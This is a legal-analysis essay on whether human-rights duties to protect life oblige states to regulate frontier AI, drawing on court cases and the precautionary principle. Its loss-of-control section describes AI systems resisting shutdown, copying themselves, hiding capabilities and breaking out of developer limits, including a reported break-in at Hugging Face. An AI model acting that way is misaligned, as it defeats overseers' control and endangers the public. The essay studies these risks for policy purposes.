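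*Budayeva and Others v. Russia* (2008) applied similar reasoning to a natural hazard. Mudslides regularly threatened a town in the Caucasus, and in 1999 one damaged the town's protective dam. The agency monitoring the slopes asked the authorities to repair the dam and set up a warning system that would give people time to leave. They did neither, and the mudslides of July 2000 killed the first applicant's husband and injured other people. The Court found a violation even though it gives governments more freedom in how they handle natural disasters, which are beyond human control, than in how they handle dangers that people create. A government could not claim that extra freedom for AI, since companies choose to build the models.

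*Portillo Cáceres v. Paraguay* is the closest legal parallel to the case of AI companies, because the Human Rights Committee decided it under the Covenant and private businesses caused the harm. Large soya farms sprayed pesticides near the homes of small farmers. In January 2011, Rubén Portillo Cáceres died after showing symptoms of poisoning, and others from the community went to hospital. A Paraguayan court ruled that year that the authorities had failed to protect the residents, but the spraying continued.

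In 2019, the Committee found that Paraguay had violated the article 6 rights of the survivors as well as those of the dead man. It considered heavy spraying a reasonably foreseeable threat to life because the spraying had contaminated the residents' wells, rivers and crops. Paraguay had offered no other explanation for the poisonings. The state knew about the danger and did not enforce adequate controls, although it had not done any of the spraying itself.

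In all three cases that the state lost, officials had received specific warnings and could have taken an obvious precaution. Governments have also received many warnings about AI, but there is less agreement on what precaution would correspond to the gas pipes, especially for loss of control. A court would find it harder to rule against a government for omitting a precaution that nobody could describe.

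### What the rules for a dangerous activity must cover

In the rubbish tip case, the European Court of Human Rights set out general requirements for how states must regulate dangerous activities. The regulations must suit the activity's special features and level of risk. They must govern its licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision, and must require everyone concerned to take practical steps to protect people. The Court particularly emphasised the public's right to information. It also required procedures for identifying technical shortcomings and errors by those responsible.

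No court has applied this list to an AI company. The table suggests what each item could mean for a developer of frontier models.

| What the rules must cover | Possible rule for a frontier AI developer |
|---|---|
| Licensing | Approval before a large training run |
| Setting up | Secure test environments, ready before training starts |
| Operation | Tests for dangerous abilities during training, and a halt if the results are bad enough |
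| Security | Protection of model weights against thieves, including the company's own staff |
| Supervision | Inspectors who can examine models and internal records |
| Public information | Published summaries of known dangers and serious incidents |
| Finding faults | Compulsory reports of near misses, and protection for employees who disclose them |

The items support each other. A licence based on a safety plan does not protect people if no inspector checks whether the company follows the plan. Turkey's waste rules required gas drainage, but the authorities did not comply with them at the tip, and the lack of coherent supervision was one of the Court's main reasons for finding a violation.

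Publishing information is not enough by itself either. The Court held that, without more practical measures, even a proper warning to the residents would not have absolved Turkey. People who live beside a rubbish tip can at least consider moving, but if an AI developer published an honest account of how its model might help someone start a pandemic, readers could do very little to protect themselves.

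According to the European Court of Human Rights, a state that authorises a dangerous activity must use rules and sufficient control to reduce the risk to "a reasonable minimum". It does not have to eliminate the risk. If damage still occurs, the state has breached its duty only if the rules or the control were insufficient. It is not responsible for one person's negligence or a chain of unfortunate events. Suppose a state required an AI company to keep its model weights on isolated computers and inspectors regularly checked that it did, but an engineer secretly copied the weights onto a laptop. The state would probably have met its duty, even if many people died as a result.

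A "reasonable minimum" of risk is a hard standard to accept when the possible harm is human extinction. A one-in-a-thousand annual chance of an explosion might be tolerable at a remote factory where it could kill three workers, but hardly anyone would accept the same odds of killing everyone. The Court's instruction to consider the level of potential risk to life leaves room for a stricter standard, but it sets no number, so a legislature would have to choose one.

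Governments also have some freedom in how they meet the duty. In *Brincat and Others v. Malta* (2014), which concerned asbestos at a state-run shipyard, the European Court of Human Rights left open the possibility that a state might sometimes protect people adequately in practice without the relevant legislation. Malta lost because its laws were deficient and the masks it gave workers were inadequate. A government that prefers informal arrangements with AI companies might rely on this possibility, but it would have to show that those arrangements worked. *Asserting the Right to Life*, Xenos's study of how Article 2 applies to industry, observes that relying exclusively on measures such as self-regulation has not prevented human rights violations.

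### Which test fits an AI laboratory

The *Osman* test fits some situations involving AI quite well. Suppose a man tells a chatbot in detail how he plans to kill his former wife, and the company reports him to the police. The police then know about a possible danger to an identified woman, and if it is real and immediate, they must do what they reasonably can to protect her.

The test is ill-suited to catastrophic risk because it requires an intended victim whom the police could guard, and an engineered pathogen has none. Applied strictly, it would oblige the state to protect people from a single murderer but not from a mass killer. The Court has already relaxed this requirement in some cases, for instance where prisoners on leave killed strangers, and has recognised a duty to protect society in general.

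The Court's reasons for limiting the duty in *Osman* are also much weaker for AI laboratories. Police officers can't watch everyone who behaves strangely, and they may not lock people up merely on suspicion. But few companies can train a frontier model, and a government can easily identify them and can inspect their work without detaining anybody. The dangerous-activities test suits laboratories better because it concerns whether the state has controlled a known source of danger, whoever the victims might be.

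A defender of AI companies would object that developing software is unlike the activities that the European Court of Human Rights has treated as dangerous, which include running a reservoir, testing nuclear weapons, making rocket fuel and exposing workers to asbestos. Scientists could explain how each of those might kill people. Most AI training harms nobody, and the building where it happens is no more dangerous to its neighbours than any other building full of computers. If every technology that could conceivably cause a disaster counted as a dangerous activity, the category would cover most of engineering.

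This is a good objection to classifying all AI development as dangerous, but it is less convincing once tests have shown that a particular model can help an amateur make a pathogen. The model then resembles a firearm, which the Court regards as inherently risky. In *Kotilainen and Others v. Finland* (2020), police had not confiscated a gun from a student whose internet posts contained no specific threats but cast doubt on his fitness to have one. He then killed people at his school. The police could not have known whom he would shoot, but Finland still lost because taking the gun away was a reasonable precaution. A state that knows a model is dangerous would similarly have to control access to it, even before knowing who might use it to kill.

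Loss of control is harder to classify. An AI system that acts against its operators' intentions looks more like a faulty reactor than a gun, but engineers understand reactors far better. The general duty still applies, because in *Öneryildiz* the Court extended it to any activity in which the right to life may be at stake. It remains doubtful whether a state must impose the full set of controls before anyone has shown that such a system could kill people.

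The private ownership of most AI laboratories makes little difference to the state's duty. In *Öneryildiz*, the authorities had set up the tip themselves, which strengthened the case against them. But in *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation where private parties had illegally dumped, buried and burned waste on private land near Naples for years. Italy should have established the extent of the pollution, managed the risk, studied its effects on health, acted against the dumping and informed residents in good time. The applicants did not have to prove that a particular substance had caused a particular illness. A government therefore could not avoid responsibility for a dangerous laboratory just because it had never licensed the laboratory.

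Using the dangerous-activities test instead of *Osman* does not remove every difficulty about timing. According to Doughty Street Chambers' *Railway deaths and Article 2 ECHR*, this test also requires that the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk". That requirement does not necessarily rule out claims about future AI. The explosion in Istanbul came almost two years after the experts' report, and the Court considered that the risk had existed long before the report. The danger was immediate because the gas was already there, even though nobody could say when it would ignite.

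By that reasoning, a laboratory that keeps a model proven capable of helping to create pathogens on badly protected computers already creates an immediate risk, even if nobody steals the model for three years. Like the imminence test for emergencies, this reasoning does little to support a moratorium on models that nobody has built.

Courts may also interpret "immediate" more narrowly than in the rubbish-tip case. In a Swedish suicide case, Strasbourg Observers (2025) criticised the European Court for considering only the last days of the victim's life and overlooking a persistent threat that had been foreseeable for much longer. A court that took the same approach to AI might examine only the final model before a disaster and miss a danger that had grown over several generations.

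The Human Rights Committee's wording is more favourable to early action, because General Comment 36 requires a reasonably foreseeable threat and does not add that it must be immediate. A government could reply that the Committee based the duty partly on *Osman* and *Sawhoyamaxa*, an Inter-American case about an indigenous community in Paraguay, and that both required an immediate risk. But the Committee probably chose its words deliberately, since it used "reasonably foreseeable" in paragraphs 7, 18 and 21 and applied that test in the pesticides case without separately requiring immediacy.

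### The climate opinions of 2025

In July 2025, two international courts published advisory opinions on climate change. Such opinions carry authority but do not bind states as a judgment would. The International Court of Justice, in *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change*, held that states must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate system. It called for a stringent standard because the threat is so serious. What each state must do depends partly on its capabilities and on current scientific knowledge. A state can breach the duty by failing to regulate emissions from private companies.

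The Inter-American Court of Human Rights issued *Advisory Opinion OC-32/25* at the request of Chile and Colombia. The opinion requires states to exercise "enhanced due diligence" because climate change threatens severe and irreversible harm. States must assess the risks thoroughly, use the best available science, take preventive measures, monitor the results and supervise companies. The Court also declared that the prohibition on causing irreversible damage to the vital balance of the ecosystem is a peremptory norm, a rule that states may not set aside even by treaty.

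The idea that graver and less reversible dangers demand more care would apply equally well to AI, because a government owes as much care over a danger to everyone's life when it comes from software as when it comes from pollution. The Inter-American opinion is more useful here than the International Court's because it connects the higher standard to human rights, including the right to life. The International Court's stringent standard belongs mainly to a rule about harm to the environment. An engineered pathogen could kill most people without harming the environment, so that rule might not cover it. The peremptory norm has the same limitation.

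Both courts could also rely on decades of climate science and on treaties that nearly every state has joined. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights says it likewise relied on the findings of the UN's climate science panel when it held that complaints about climate policy concerned an activity capable of putting lives at risk. Catastrophic AI risk has no comparable body of evidence. Even lawyers who expect courts to apply the climate reasoning more widely tend to look to other kinds of pollution. FTB Chambers' *Putting Out Fires*, a commentary on a European pollution judgment, suggests microplastics and PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals.

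Deaths from an AI catastrophe may be easier to connect to one state's failure to act than deaths from climate change. Each country emits only part of the world's greenhouse gases, so a government can argue that its own restraint would save hardly anyone. But an AI catastrophe could come from a single laboratory, and the state where it operates might be able to prevent it alone by supervising the laboratory. Rival developers elsewhere might still create the same danger later.

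Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, go further than either court. They argue that the precautionary principle has become a general principle of international law that covers any existential risk to humanity. Under this principle, scientific uncertainty does not justify postponing protection against grave harm. They conclude that the right to life places a positive obligation on states to regulate AI.

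Article 6 already covers every reasonably foreseeable threat to life, environmental or not. Anyone suing a government over a model that tests had shown to be dangerous would therefore need the climate opinions only to argue for a higher standard of care. The precautionary principle matters more for loss of control, because the government's best defence there may be that nobody could reasonably have foreseen the threat.

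## Whether catastrophic AI risk is a reasonably foreseeable threat

The duty to protect life begins when a threat is reasonably foreseeable, but General Comment 36 gives no figure for how likely the threat must be and no rule for cases where scientists disagree about whether it exists. These gaps hardly mattered in the case of the Istanbul rubbish tip, because the danger of a methane explosion was well known. A government sued over AI would probably argue that nobody could reasonably foresee a danger that experts disagreed about. Druzin and colleagues try to rebut that argument with the precautionary principle.

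### The argument from precaution

Their argument has four steps:

1. Precaution is a general principle of international law, and it covers dangers outside the environment.
2. It shapes the right to life, which therefore obliges states to act on grave threats even while the science is unsettled.
3. Extinction caused by AI is plausible, as grave as any harm could be, and irreversible.
4. States must therefore regulate AI now, without waiting for proof.

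The best-known wording of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a 1992 UN conference on the environment. Under it, where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. The idea is that sometimes there is no proof until the damage happens. In 1991, when the science of global warming was less settled than it is now, Vanuatu's ambassador told climate negotiators that his country could not wait for conclusive proof, because "the proof, we fear, will kill us".

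Druzin and colleagues think the case for precaution is even stronger for AI than for climate change. Climate change is slow enough to allow some trial and error, but people who lost control of a system smarter than they are might never regain it. They do not claim that extinction is likely, and they say that most experts who warn of it consider the risk unclear. But they say a danger this large deserves attention until someone can rule it out.

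The three lawyers leave the form of regulation to others, so a government that accepted their whole argument would still have to choose between a licence, a publication ban and a moratorium.

### How far the principle reaches

The first step has a good deal of support. States have written precaution into treaties on the ozone layer, climate change, fish stocks, biodiversity and dumping at sea. Outside environmental law, World Trade Organization (WTO) rules let a country adopt provisional food-safety measures when the evidence is insufficient, and an EU court has applied the precautionary principle to public health and consumer safety in general.

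The international courts and tribunals that Druzin and colleagues cite are more hesitant about precaution than the paper is. In 2011, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea noted only a "trend" towards making precaution part of customary law, which binds states without a treaty. A WTO panel had found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as general or customary law. Arie Trouwborst, a legal scholar who favours a firm duty of precaution in environmental matters, wrote in 2007 that general international law did not extend that duty to other matters. The law may have changed since then. In 2024, the Law of the Sea tribunal held that states must apply the precautionary approach to greenhouse gases that pollute the sea, but that was another environmental case.

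Sometimes the principle only permits a government to act, without requiring it to. In a dispute over European restrictions on hormone-treated beef, the WTO's appeal body accepted that responsible governments may rely on a minority opinion from qualified and respected scientists. That would help a state defend an AI law against a trade complaint, and perhaps show that it had a serious reason for limiting a right, but it would not help someone suing a state for doing nothing.

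Anyone who argues from the precautionary principle that states must act on AI risk needs the principle to impose an obligation, and some courts have read it that way. The Law of the Sea tribunal held in 2011 that states sponsoring seabed mining must act where there are "plausible indications of potential risks". The EU's highest court held, in a case about electronic cigarettes, that authorities had to act once they knew of serious scientific information alleging possible harm from a relatively new product. AI would fairly easily meet either test. But both courts were applying rules that already contained the principle, and article 6 of the Covenant does not mention it.

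The law could therefore develop to include the general principle, and a court that wanted to recognise it would find plenty to cite, but a claimant would be unwise to depend on it.

### Who has to prove what

The strictest version of precaution reverses the burden of proof, so anyone proposing a dangerous activity must first show that it is safe. Druzin and colleagues admit that this version lacks sufficient international support, but they find it logical for AI because developers know most about their own models. They would keep AI products off the market until developers fully understood the potential harm, including any threat of extinction.

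No developer could meet that standard, and it is stricter than the rules for most dangerous products. Medicines regulators expect good trial evidence that a drug's benefits justify its risks, but they do not require anyone to fully understand the drug. Doctors have prescribed some useful drugs for decades without knowing exactly how they work.

In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), Argentina argued before the International Court of Justice that the burden of proof should be reversed. It relied on the precautionary approach it saw in the two countries' 1975 treaty on the river. The Court replied that precaution might be relevant to interpreting the treaty but did not shift the burden, and that a party asserting a fact must establish it. The Court found that Uruguay had breached its duties to cooperate with Argentina while planning the mills, but not its substantive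 duties to protect the environment.

*Separate opinion of Judge Cançado Trindade* records that the judge voted with the majority. He is also one of the main authorities for the view that precaution may oblige states to act, so that obligation evidently does not depend on reversing the burden.

*Pulp Mills* was a dispute between two states over a river treaty, so a human rights body may treat evidence differently. In the Paraguayan pesticides case, for example, the Human Rights Committee held the state's failure to offer another explanation for the poisonings against it. The International Court of Justice also expected the respondent in *Pulp Mills* to provide evidence in its possession. This approach would be a sensible compromise for AI. Claimants would have to show a credible danger, but a government that had received a company's test results could not withhold them and then argue that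 the claimants had no data.

The ordinary burdens of proof tend to favour permitting AI. A state that restricts AI has to justify the restriction under the Siracusa Principles, whereas anyone challenging a state that permits it has to prove that the state neglected a foreseeable threat. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the state may therefore lose in the first case but win in the second.

### What the Committee wrote about precaution

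The phrase "precautionary approach" appears once in General Comment 36, in paragraph 62, which deals with environmental degradation, climate change and unsustainable development. The UN Human Rights Committee says there that states should "pay due regard" to this approach. The paragraph also connects the right to life, under article 6, with states' existing obligations under international environmental law. There is no comparable body of law on AI that could inform how article 6 is interpreted.

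The UN Human Rights Committee chose the weak wording deliberately. According to its *Summary record of the 3547th meeting* (2018), Committee member Olivier de Frouville objected on 19 October 2018 that "pay due regard" was too weak and proposed "implement" or "comply with". Yuval Shany, who was in charge of the draft, answered that precaution was a controversial concept in international law and that a number of states had objected to including it. De Frouville said he had seen no strong objections and called precaution a cornerstone of international law. Shany offered to copy the Rio Declaration, under which states apply the approach according to their capabilities, but warned that this would make a duty to protect life depend on a state's means. The Committee kept "pay due regard".

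This exchange weakens the second step of the argument. Druzin and colleagues quote Shany telling a meeting two years earlier that states could not protect life effectively by intervening at the last minute and had to deal with causes. They take this as support for precaution against large and uncertain threats in general. But when Shany had to choose the wording, he would not commit states to precaution even on the environment, where the precautionary principle is strongest.

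The regional cases do not fill the gap. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights held in 2017 that states must follow the precautionary principle to protect life even without scientific certainty, but it was discussing environmental damage. The European Court of Human Rights relied on the principle in *Tătar v. Romania*, which concerned industrial risks that Romania had failed to evaluate seriously, and found a violation of the right to private and family life. The danger at the Istanbul rubbish tip, which Druzin and colleagues also cite as one that had yet to materialise, did materialise, and only its timing had been in doubt.

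Two other paragraphs of General Comment 36 are more useful to them than paragraph 62. In paragraph 65, the UN Human Rights Committee says that states should not develop and operate autonomous weapons that lack human compassion and judgment unless it has been established that their use conforms with article 6. This nearly reverses the burden of proof, and it concerns a new technology with no connection to the environment. But the paragraph covers weapons, and a general-purpose model is not a weapon merely because someone could misuse it.

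In paragraph 66, the Committee writes that states "must" do everything necessary to prevent weapons of mass destruction from spreading, including to terrorists and other non-state groups, although it ties this duty to states' other international obligations. An AI model that gave people instructions for making a pandemic pathogen would spread the means of making such a weapon. Somebody worried about misuse could therefore rely on this paragraph without invoking the precautionary principle.

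The Committee can also apply the ordinary words of article 6 to uncertain dangers, which is simpler than adopting a new principle. A danger can be foreseeable even if it will probably not happen. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend can foresee a collision, although most drivers who do this do not crash. The words of article 6 cover credible dangers but not speculation, so most of the dispute is about how credible a danger has to be.

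### Certain benefits and speculative harm

In a 2022 chapter that Druzin and colleagues answer at length, law professor John McGinnis argues that the case against regulating AI for existential risk is overwhelming. He says AI is certain to bring substantial benefits, whereas there is no consensus that it could destroy humanity. He adds that the threat is not imminent and should be discounted because it is unlikely, and that regulators should wait until they know more.

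His point about benefits is stronger because some of the benefits are lives saved. UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI encourages states to use AI to protect the right to life, for instance by containing outbreaks of disease. If a halt delayed a treatment by two years, people whom the treatment would have saved might die in that time, and Article 6 protects them too.

However, McGinnis's argument works far better against a moratorium than against an inspection, because it compares the benefits of AI with its risks, and a regulator rarely has to choose between allowing AI and forgoing it. The relevant comparison is between the burden a particular rule would impose and the harm it would prevent. If a licensing authority takes three months to check a model, the check delays that model by three months but doesn't require anyone to give up AI.

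McGinnis draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who criticised strong versions of the precautionary principle in his book *Laws of Fear*. Sunstein wrote that, taken literally, they forbid everything, since regulating and failing to regulate both carry risks. But he made an exception for potential catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability. Under what he called an Anti-Catastrophe Principle, regulators may insist on a large margin of safety and should choose the cheapest means of getting it. Druzin and colleagues are right that this principle supports their position more than McGinnis's.

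The size of a possible harm should matter, since a one-in-100,000 chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80,000 expected deaths. But a threat must first meet some minimum standard of credibility. Otherwise a government would have to act on every prediction of catastrophe, because anyone can produce a large number by imagining enough victims. McGinnis recommends waiting for greater knowledge, but waiting does not establish credibility unless somebody has a duty to look for that knowledge.

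### Four decisions on uncertain danger

The UN Human Rights Committee's *Views adopted by the Committee under article 5 (4)* (2020) describes the case of Ioane Teitiota, who left Kiribati and sought protection in New Zealand. Kiribati's Pacific islands rise no more than three metres above the sea. Salt water had spoiled wells and crops, storms had flooded homes, and disputes over the shrinking land had sometimes turned deadly. A New Zealand tribunal believed everything Teitiota said about his own life but rejected his claim. It found no evidence that he would be unable to obtain drinking water or grow food. His wife feared that their children might drown in a storm surge, but the tribunal wanted evidence that such deaths were happening regularly and, without it, considered the risk "conjecture or surmise".

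New Zealand deported him in 2015, and he complained to the Committee. It agreed to examine the complaint but found that New Zealand's decision to deport him was not clearly arbitrary, a manifest error or a denial of justice, according to InforMEA, a database of environmental law, and so did not breach article 6. Two of the eighteen members who took part dissented. The majority also thought that the ten to fifteen years before the islands might become uninhabitable gave Kiribati time to protect its people, with help from abroad.

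The case is a poor guide to what Kiribati or a polluting country owed him. His complaint was against the country that deported him, and the Committee was checking whether that country's tribunals had made serious errors. The New Zealand tribunal also took its requirement of an "imminent" risk from the rules on who may complain to the Committee. General Comment 36 does not make imminence a condition of the duty to protect life.

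*Daniel Billy v. Australia*, from 2022, is closer, because a group of Torres Strait Islanders complained about their own government's response to rising seas. Druzin and colleagues cite it to show that the Committee will consider threats ten to fifteen years away. The case does show this, but the islanders lost on the right to life (article 6), although the Committee found violations of their rights to home and family life and to their culture. The majority was not satisfied that they faced a real and reasonably foreseeable risk of physical danger, and it again considered that the government had time to act. Australia was already building sea walls. Several members would have found a breach of article 6.

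Together, the two island cases support giving a government more time to act when a harm is far off, provided that it is using that time. An AI company's regulator could not rely on this reasoning if it had done nothing. The comparison also fails where the chance to prevent a disaster ends long before the disaster arrives, as it might if an AI system escaped, whereas sea walls are still worth building after the water has begun to rise.

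In *Cannavacciuolo*, the case about toxic waste near Naples, the European Court of Human Rights was more willing to act on incomplete science and referred to a precautionary approach. Doubt about how the pollution had affected each resident did not excuse Italy, because a state could hardly benefit from uncertainty that its own investigations should have reduced.

This is the best European authority for applying the duty to AI, but it has important limits. Before anybody dumped toxic waste near Naples, scientists knew that it makes people ill. The uncertainty was about how much harm it had caused, and to whom. With an AI system that escapes human control, people disagree about whether the harm could happen at all.

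Only one of the four decisions concerned the end of the world. A German woman living in Switzerland feared that a collider built by CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, would create tiny black holes that might grow and swallow the Earth. She asked the German courts to make her government intervene. In February 2010, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court refused to hear her complaint because she had not coherently explained how the harm could occur in a way that addressed the scientific evidence. A general distrust of physics was not enough. The Court added that, however great the feared damage, she still had to show at least a conceivable link between the experiments and the disaster.

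Sceptics about AI could reasonably quote that last point, because it means that alleging a risk of extinction is not enough to get a case heard. Still, the requirement is low, and the physicists had an answer that AI developers lack. Cosmic rays with more energy than the collider produces have been striking the Earth and other bodies in space for billions of years, and the Earth has survived. There is no similar natural experiment with machines more capable than people.

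In these four cases, judges and committee members asked for a believable account of how the harm would happen more than for a precise probability. They were also more patient with a government that was investigating or preparing. AI's two main dangers differ considerably in how well they meet that standard.

### Misuse

In the misuse scenario, somebody who wants to kill many people gets the knowledge he lacks from an AI model, then makes and releases a pathogen. Such people exist. In 1993 the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo and harmed nobody, largely because it had used a harmless vaccine strain. Two years later it killed people on the Tokyo underground with nerve gas. The sect had money and trained scientists but still got the biology wrong, a mistake that good advice might have corrected.

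Developers have told governments that their models may be approaching that role. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI added stricter safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice with biological weapons. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, prepared by a large group of experts with the backing of some thirty governments, noted the same pattern among developers.

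Saying that a risk cannot be ruled out is weaker than saying it has been shown. A model may answer written questions about virology very well, while the person in the lab still contaminates his cultures or fails to keep the virus alive. Terrorists may also prefer simpler weapons. A cynic could suspect companies of using such warnings to advertise how powerful their products are, although this would be an odd way to advertise because it invites regulators to restrict the products.

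These doubts affect how likely an attack is, and they would matter a great deal in deciding how strict the rules should be, but they do not make the danger unforeseeable. The police can foresee that a stolen rifle may kill somebody even if most thieves would never fire it. When a developer reports that its tests cannot rule out that a model would give serious help with a weapon, the government has a specific warning from the party that knows the model best. The experts' report on the Istanbul tip was a similar warning, though the experts were more certain.

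The misuse of a model with such test results is therefore very probably a reasonably foreseeable threat to life. That conclusion does not extend to every model above a compute threshold. But the state can learn which models are dangerous only if somebody tests them, so the foreseeable danger from some models justifies at least brief testing of the others.

Cyberattacks are even harder for a government to call unforeseeable, because the UN Human Rights Committee listed them in 2018 among the disasters for which states should prepare.

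### Loss of control

Druzin and colleagues begin their account of loss of control with two problems. Developers may fail to give a system the goals they intended, and they may be unable to stop it when it pursues the wrong ones. Drawing on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, they argue that almost any goal gives a sufficiently capable system reasons to avoid being switched off, to resist changes to its goal and to acquire resources. A system cannot finish its task once somebody has unplugged it, so it could have reason to resist shutdown without any hostility toward people. It might copy itself across the internet, conceal its capabilities, or become so useful to power grids and banks that nobody would dare to shut it down.

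The three lawyers combine the two problems, loss of control and bad goals, in a table with four outcomes. If people can control the system, they can correct its bad behaviour. If they have lost control but the system's goals are good, the result is uncomfortable but not catastrophic. Disaster requires both failures at once, which is a helpful correction to the idea that any loss of control ends in extinction. The lawyers acknowledge further uncertainties, including that a system's self-improvement might slow down and stop, and that people might still manage to switch it off.

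Much of this is theory, some of it based on thought experiments such as Bostrom's machine that turns everything, including people, into paper clips. In 2024 the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, dismissed a Californian safety bill as forcing developers to write "speculative fiction". If theory were the only evidence, a court might see AI risk as similar to the collider risk.

There are two reasons why it should not. The first is that many leading AI researchers share the worry about control, whereas most particle physicists disagreed with the collider's critics. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of language-processing researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

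Their next claim, that these respondents put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, confuses two surveys. The first asked the language researchers only whether a catastrophe was plausible, and someone who put the chance at one in a thousand could have agreed. The 10% figure comes from a separate survey by the research group AI Impacts, which asked machine-learning researchers about extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. About half of those who answered gave a chance of at least 10%, but the median was 5%, and fewer than one in five of the invited researchers replied. People who worry about extinction may have been more likely to respond.

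The surveys of AI researchers are good evidence that informed people take the danger seriously, which is roughly what the Seabed Disputes Chamber meant by "plausible indications" of risk. But they are nearly worthless as measurements of the danger, partly because building AI systems is not enough for a researcher to know the probability of something that has never happened.

The other reason is the recent behaviour of AI systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which showed that models can act outside the limits their developer has set and harm another organisation. A lawyer can now cite a real incident for that step in the argument instead of relying on the paper clip thought experiment. The incident is much weaker evidence that AI systems could stay permanently beyond human reach, and weaker still that they could kill people on a mass scale.

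Developers have generally rated the danger from their existing models as low. Anthropic, for example, concluded in a 2025 assessment that the risk of one of its models causing a catastrophe through sabotage was very low but not negligible. Companies have an obvious interest in reporting low risk, but they also have the best access to the evidence, so a court should not ignore their ratings. A more serious limitation is that each rating applies to one model under particular safeguards and does not cover successors the company has not yet trained.

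Sceptical researchers go further and doubt that current methods will produce systems capable of taking over. Druzin and colleagues cite, as evidence against their own position, a pair who in June 2023 estimated a 0.4% chance of transformative AI by 2043. Others have pointed to the peculiar mistakes that language models make because they learn by predicting text. Criticisms from 2023 or 2024 concern models that developers have since replaced, so they carry less weight than they did. The underlying objection is still fair, because a system's skill at mathematics or programming does not show that it would seek power or could keep it.

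On this evidence, extinction through loss of control is plausible but hard to call reasonably foreseeable in the sense courts have used so far. Every account of how it would happen still relies on at least one step that no system has taken, and experts dispute several of the steps. The International AI Safety Report of 2026 also found experts divided on how likely loss of control is. A court that adopted the precautionary principle in full might accept the threat anyway, but one that applied *Billy* probably would not.

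Article 6 protects people from threats to life, including those far smaller than extinction. An AI agent could endanger lives if it exceeded its instructions, broke into a hospital's network and disabled the machines that keep patients alive. This would not require superintelligence or a permanent escape from human control. AI agents have already exceeded their instructions, and human hackers could already cause this kind of harm. A government would therefore struggle to argue that it could not reasonably foresee such an incident.

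Druzin and colleagues therefore make their task harder than necessary by beginning with extinction. A claimant could begin with the hospital and ask for many of the same precautions, such as secure test environments, supervision of the most capable agents and prompt reporting when one of them misbehaves. The claimant could then cite the larger danger as a reason to take the duty more seriously, without basing the whole case on it.

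Disagreement among experts also gives an idle government a weaker defence than it may expect. Under *Cannavacciuolo*, a state that knows of a credible danger has to investigate how serious it is, and may have to begin before anyone knows whether the worst fears are justified. For loss of control, that means testing models for the relevant abilities, or making developers do so and checking their results. A state could say that it had not foreseen the disaster if it had done this honestly and found little, but not if it had never looked. It would then be in the same position as the Istanbul councils if they had refused to let the experts onto the tip.

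## Whether a state could justify permitting AI development

A government that permits frontier AI does not have to justify doing so under the Siracusa Principles, but it must still show that it protects life adequately while development continues. The misuse of some models is very probably a foreseeable threat, so the government cannot deny the danger and must justify accepting it. It could argue that every technology leaves some risk, that AI will save lives, that rivals would build it anyway, or that restricting it would burden the state too heavily.

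How much any of these arguments can justify depends on what kind of technology frontier AI is. General Comment 36 contains rules on new drugs, autonomous weapons and weapons of mass destruction, and a government might compare frontier AI to any of them.

### Drugs, autonomous weapons and nuclear weapons

The last sentence of paragraph 16 covers procedures for activities that a state allows even though they may kill people. The UN Human Rights Committee gives the example of "protocols for administering new drugs". Such procedures must be established by law, come with effective institutional safeguards against arbitrary deaths, and be compatible with the rest of the Covenant. The example more naturally refers to medical treatment than to executions, even though the paragraph is about the death penalty. The sentence refers to "other procedures", and the Committee deals with untested lethal injections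 separately, in paragraph 40.

Under this model, a regulator lets a company test a drug on a few volunteers, then on more, then sell it, and keeps watching for side effects. The regulator knows that some patients may die. Frontier AI could go through similar stages, from training to closed testing to limited release. A government that relied on companies' promises would not be following this model, because those promises are not a procedure established by law.

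One weakness in the comparison with drugs is that people who join a drug trial have agreed to the risk, while people killed by a pathogen designed with a model's help have not. Article 7 of the Covenant forbids medical or scientific experiments on people without their free consent. It probably doesn't apply to AI development, which is not an experiment on particular people, and states also allow flights over residents who have not consented to the risk. Still, consent is one of the reasons for tolerating deaths in drug trials, so bystanders who have not consented should get more protection than volunteers.

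Under paragraph 65, which is stricter, autonomous weapons that lack human compassion and judgment should not be "developed and put into operation" until it has been established that their use conforms with article 6. This would apply directly if an army let a frontier model choose targets.

The rule might defeat itself if read literally, because nobody can test a weapon that nobody has developed. It works better if a developer may build and test a system in secure conditions but may not put it into use without proof. The rule also differs from the one for drugs in what the developer has to prove. A regulator may approve a medicine that will kill a few patients if it helps many others, whereas paragraph 65 mentions no benefits that could make up for a failure to conform.

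Paragraph 66 requires states to refrain from developing, testing, selling or using weapons of mass destruction, and to destroy the ones they have, because these weapons kill indiscriminately and on a catastrophic scale. An engineered pathogen fits that description, but an AI model that helped to design it fits less well because most people use the model for ordinary tasks such as writing emails and software. These duties also depend on states' other international obligations, and no treaty bans frontier AI, so a claimant could hardly use the paragraph to have models prohibited as such.

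Nuclear technology shows that one branch of science can fall under more than one rule. A bomb comes under paragraph 66, while a power station can operate under a licence. Frontier models differ from one another in a similar way:

- If tests find no dangerous abilities, the rule for drugs is strict enough.
- If a model gives real help with pathogens, the state could let the company run it behind safeguards, but publishing the weights would spread the means of making a weapon. The duty in paragraph 66 to stop proliferation is then the better guide.
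- If a developer cannot show that people could stop its system, the rule in paragraph 65 suits it best, although the Committee has applied that rule only to weapons.

A government cannot put a model into any of these groups until somebody has tested it, so even a permissive policy has to begin with compulsory tests.

### The risk that remains after every precaution

In the 1970s, Germany's courts had to decide whether a state could permit a technology that might cause a disaster. In December 1972, the authorities granted a first construction permit for a reactor at Kalkar. It was a fast breeder, which produces plutonium fuel as it generates electricity. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. A regional court thought parliament should have set more specific criteria for such a dangerous reactor and referred the question to the constitutional court.

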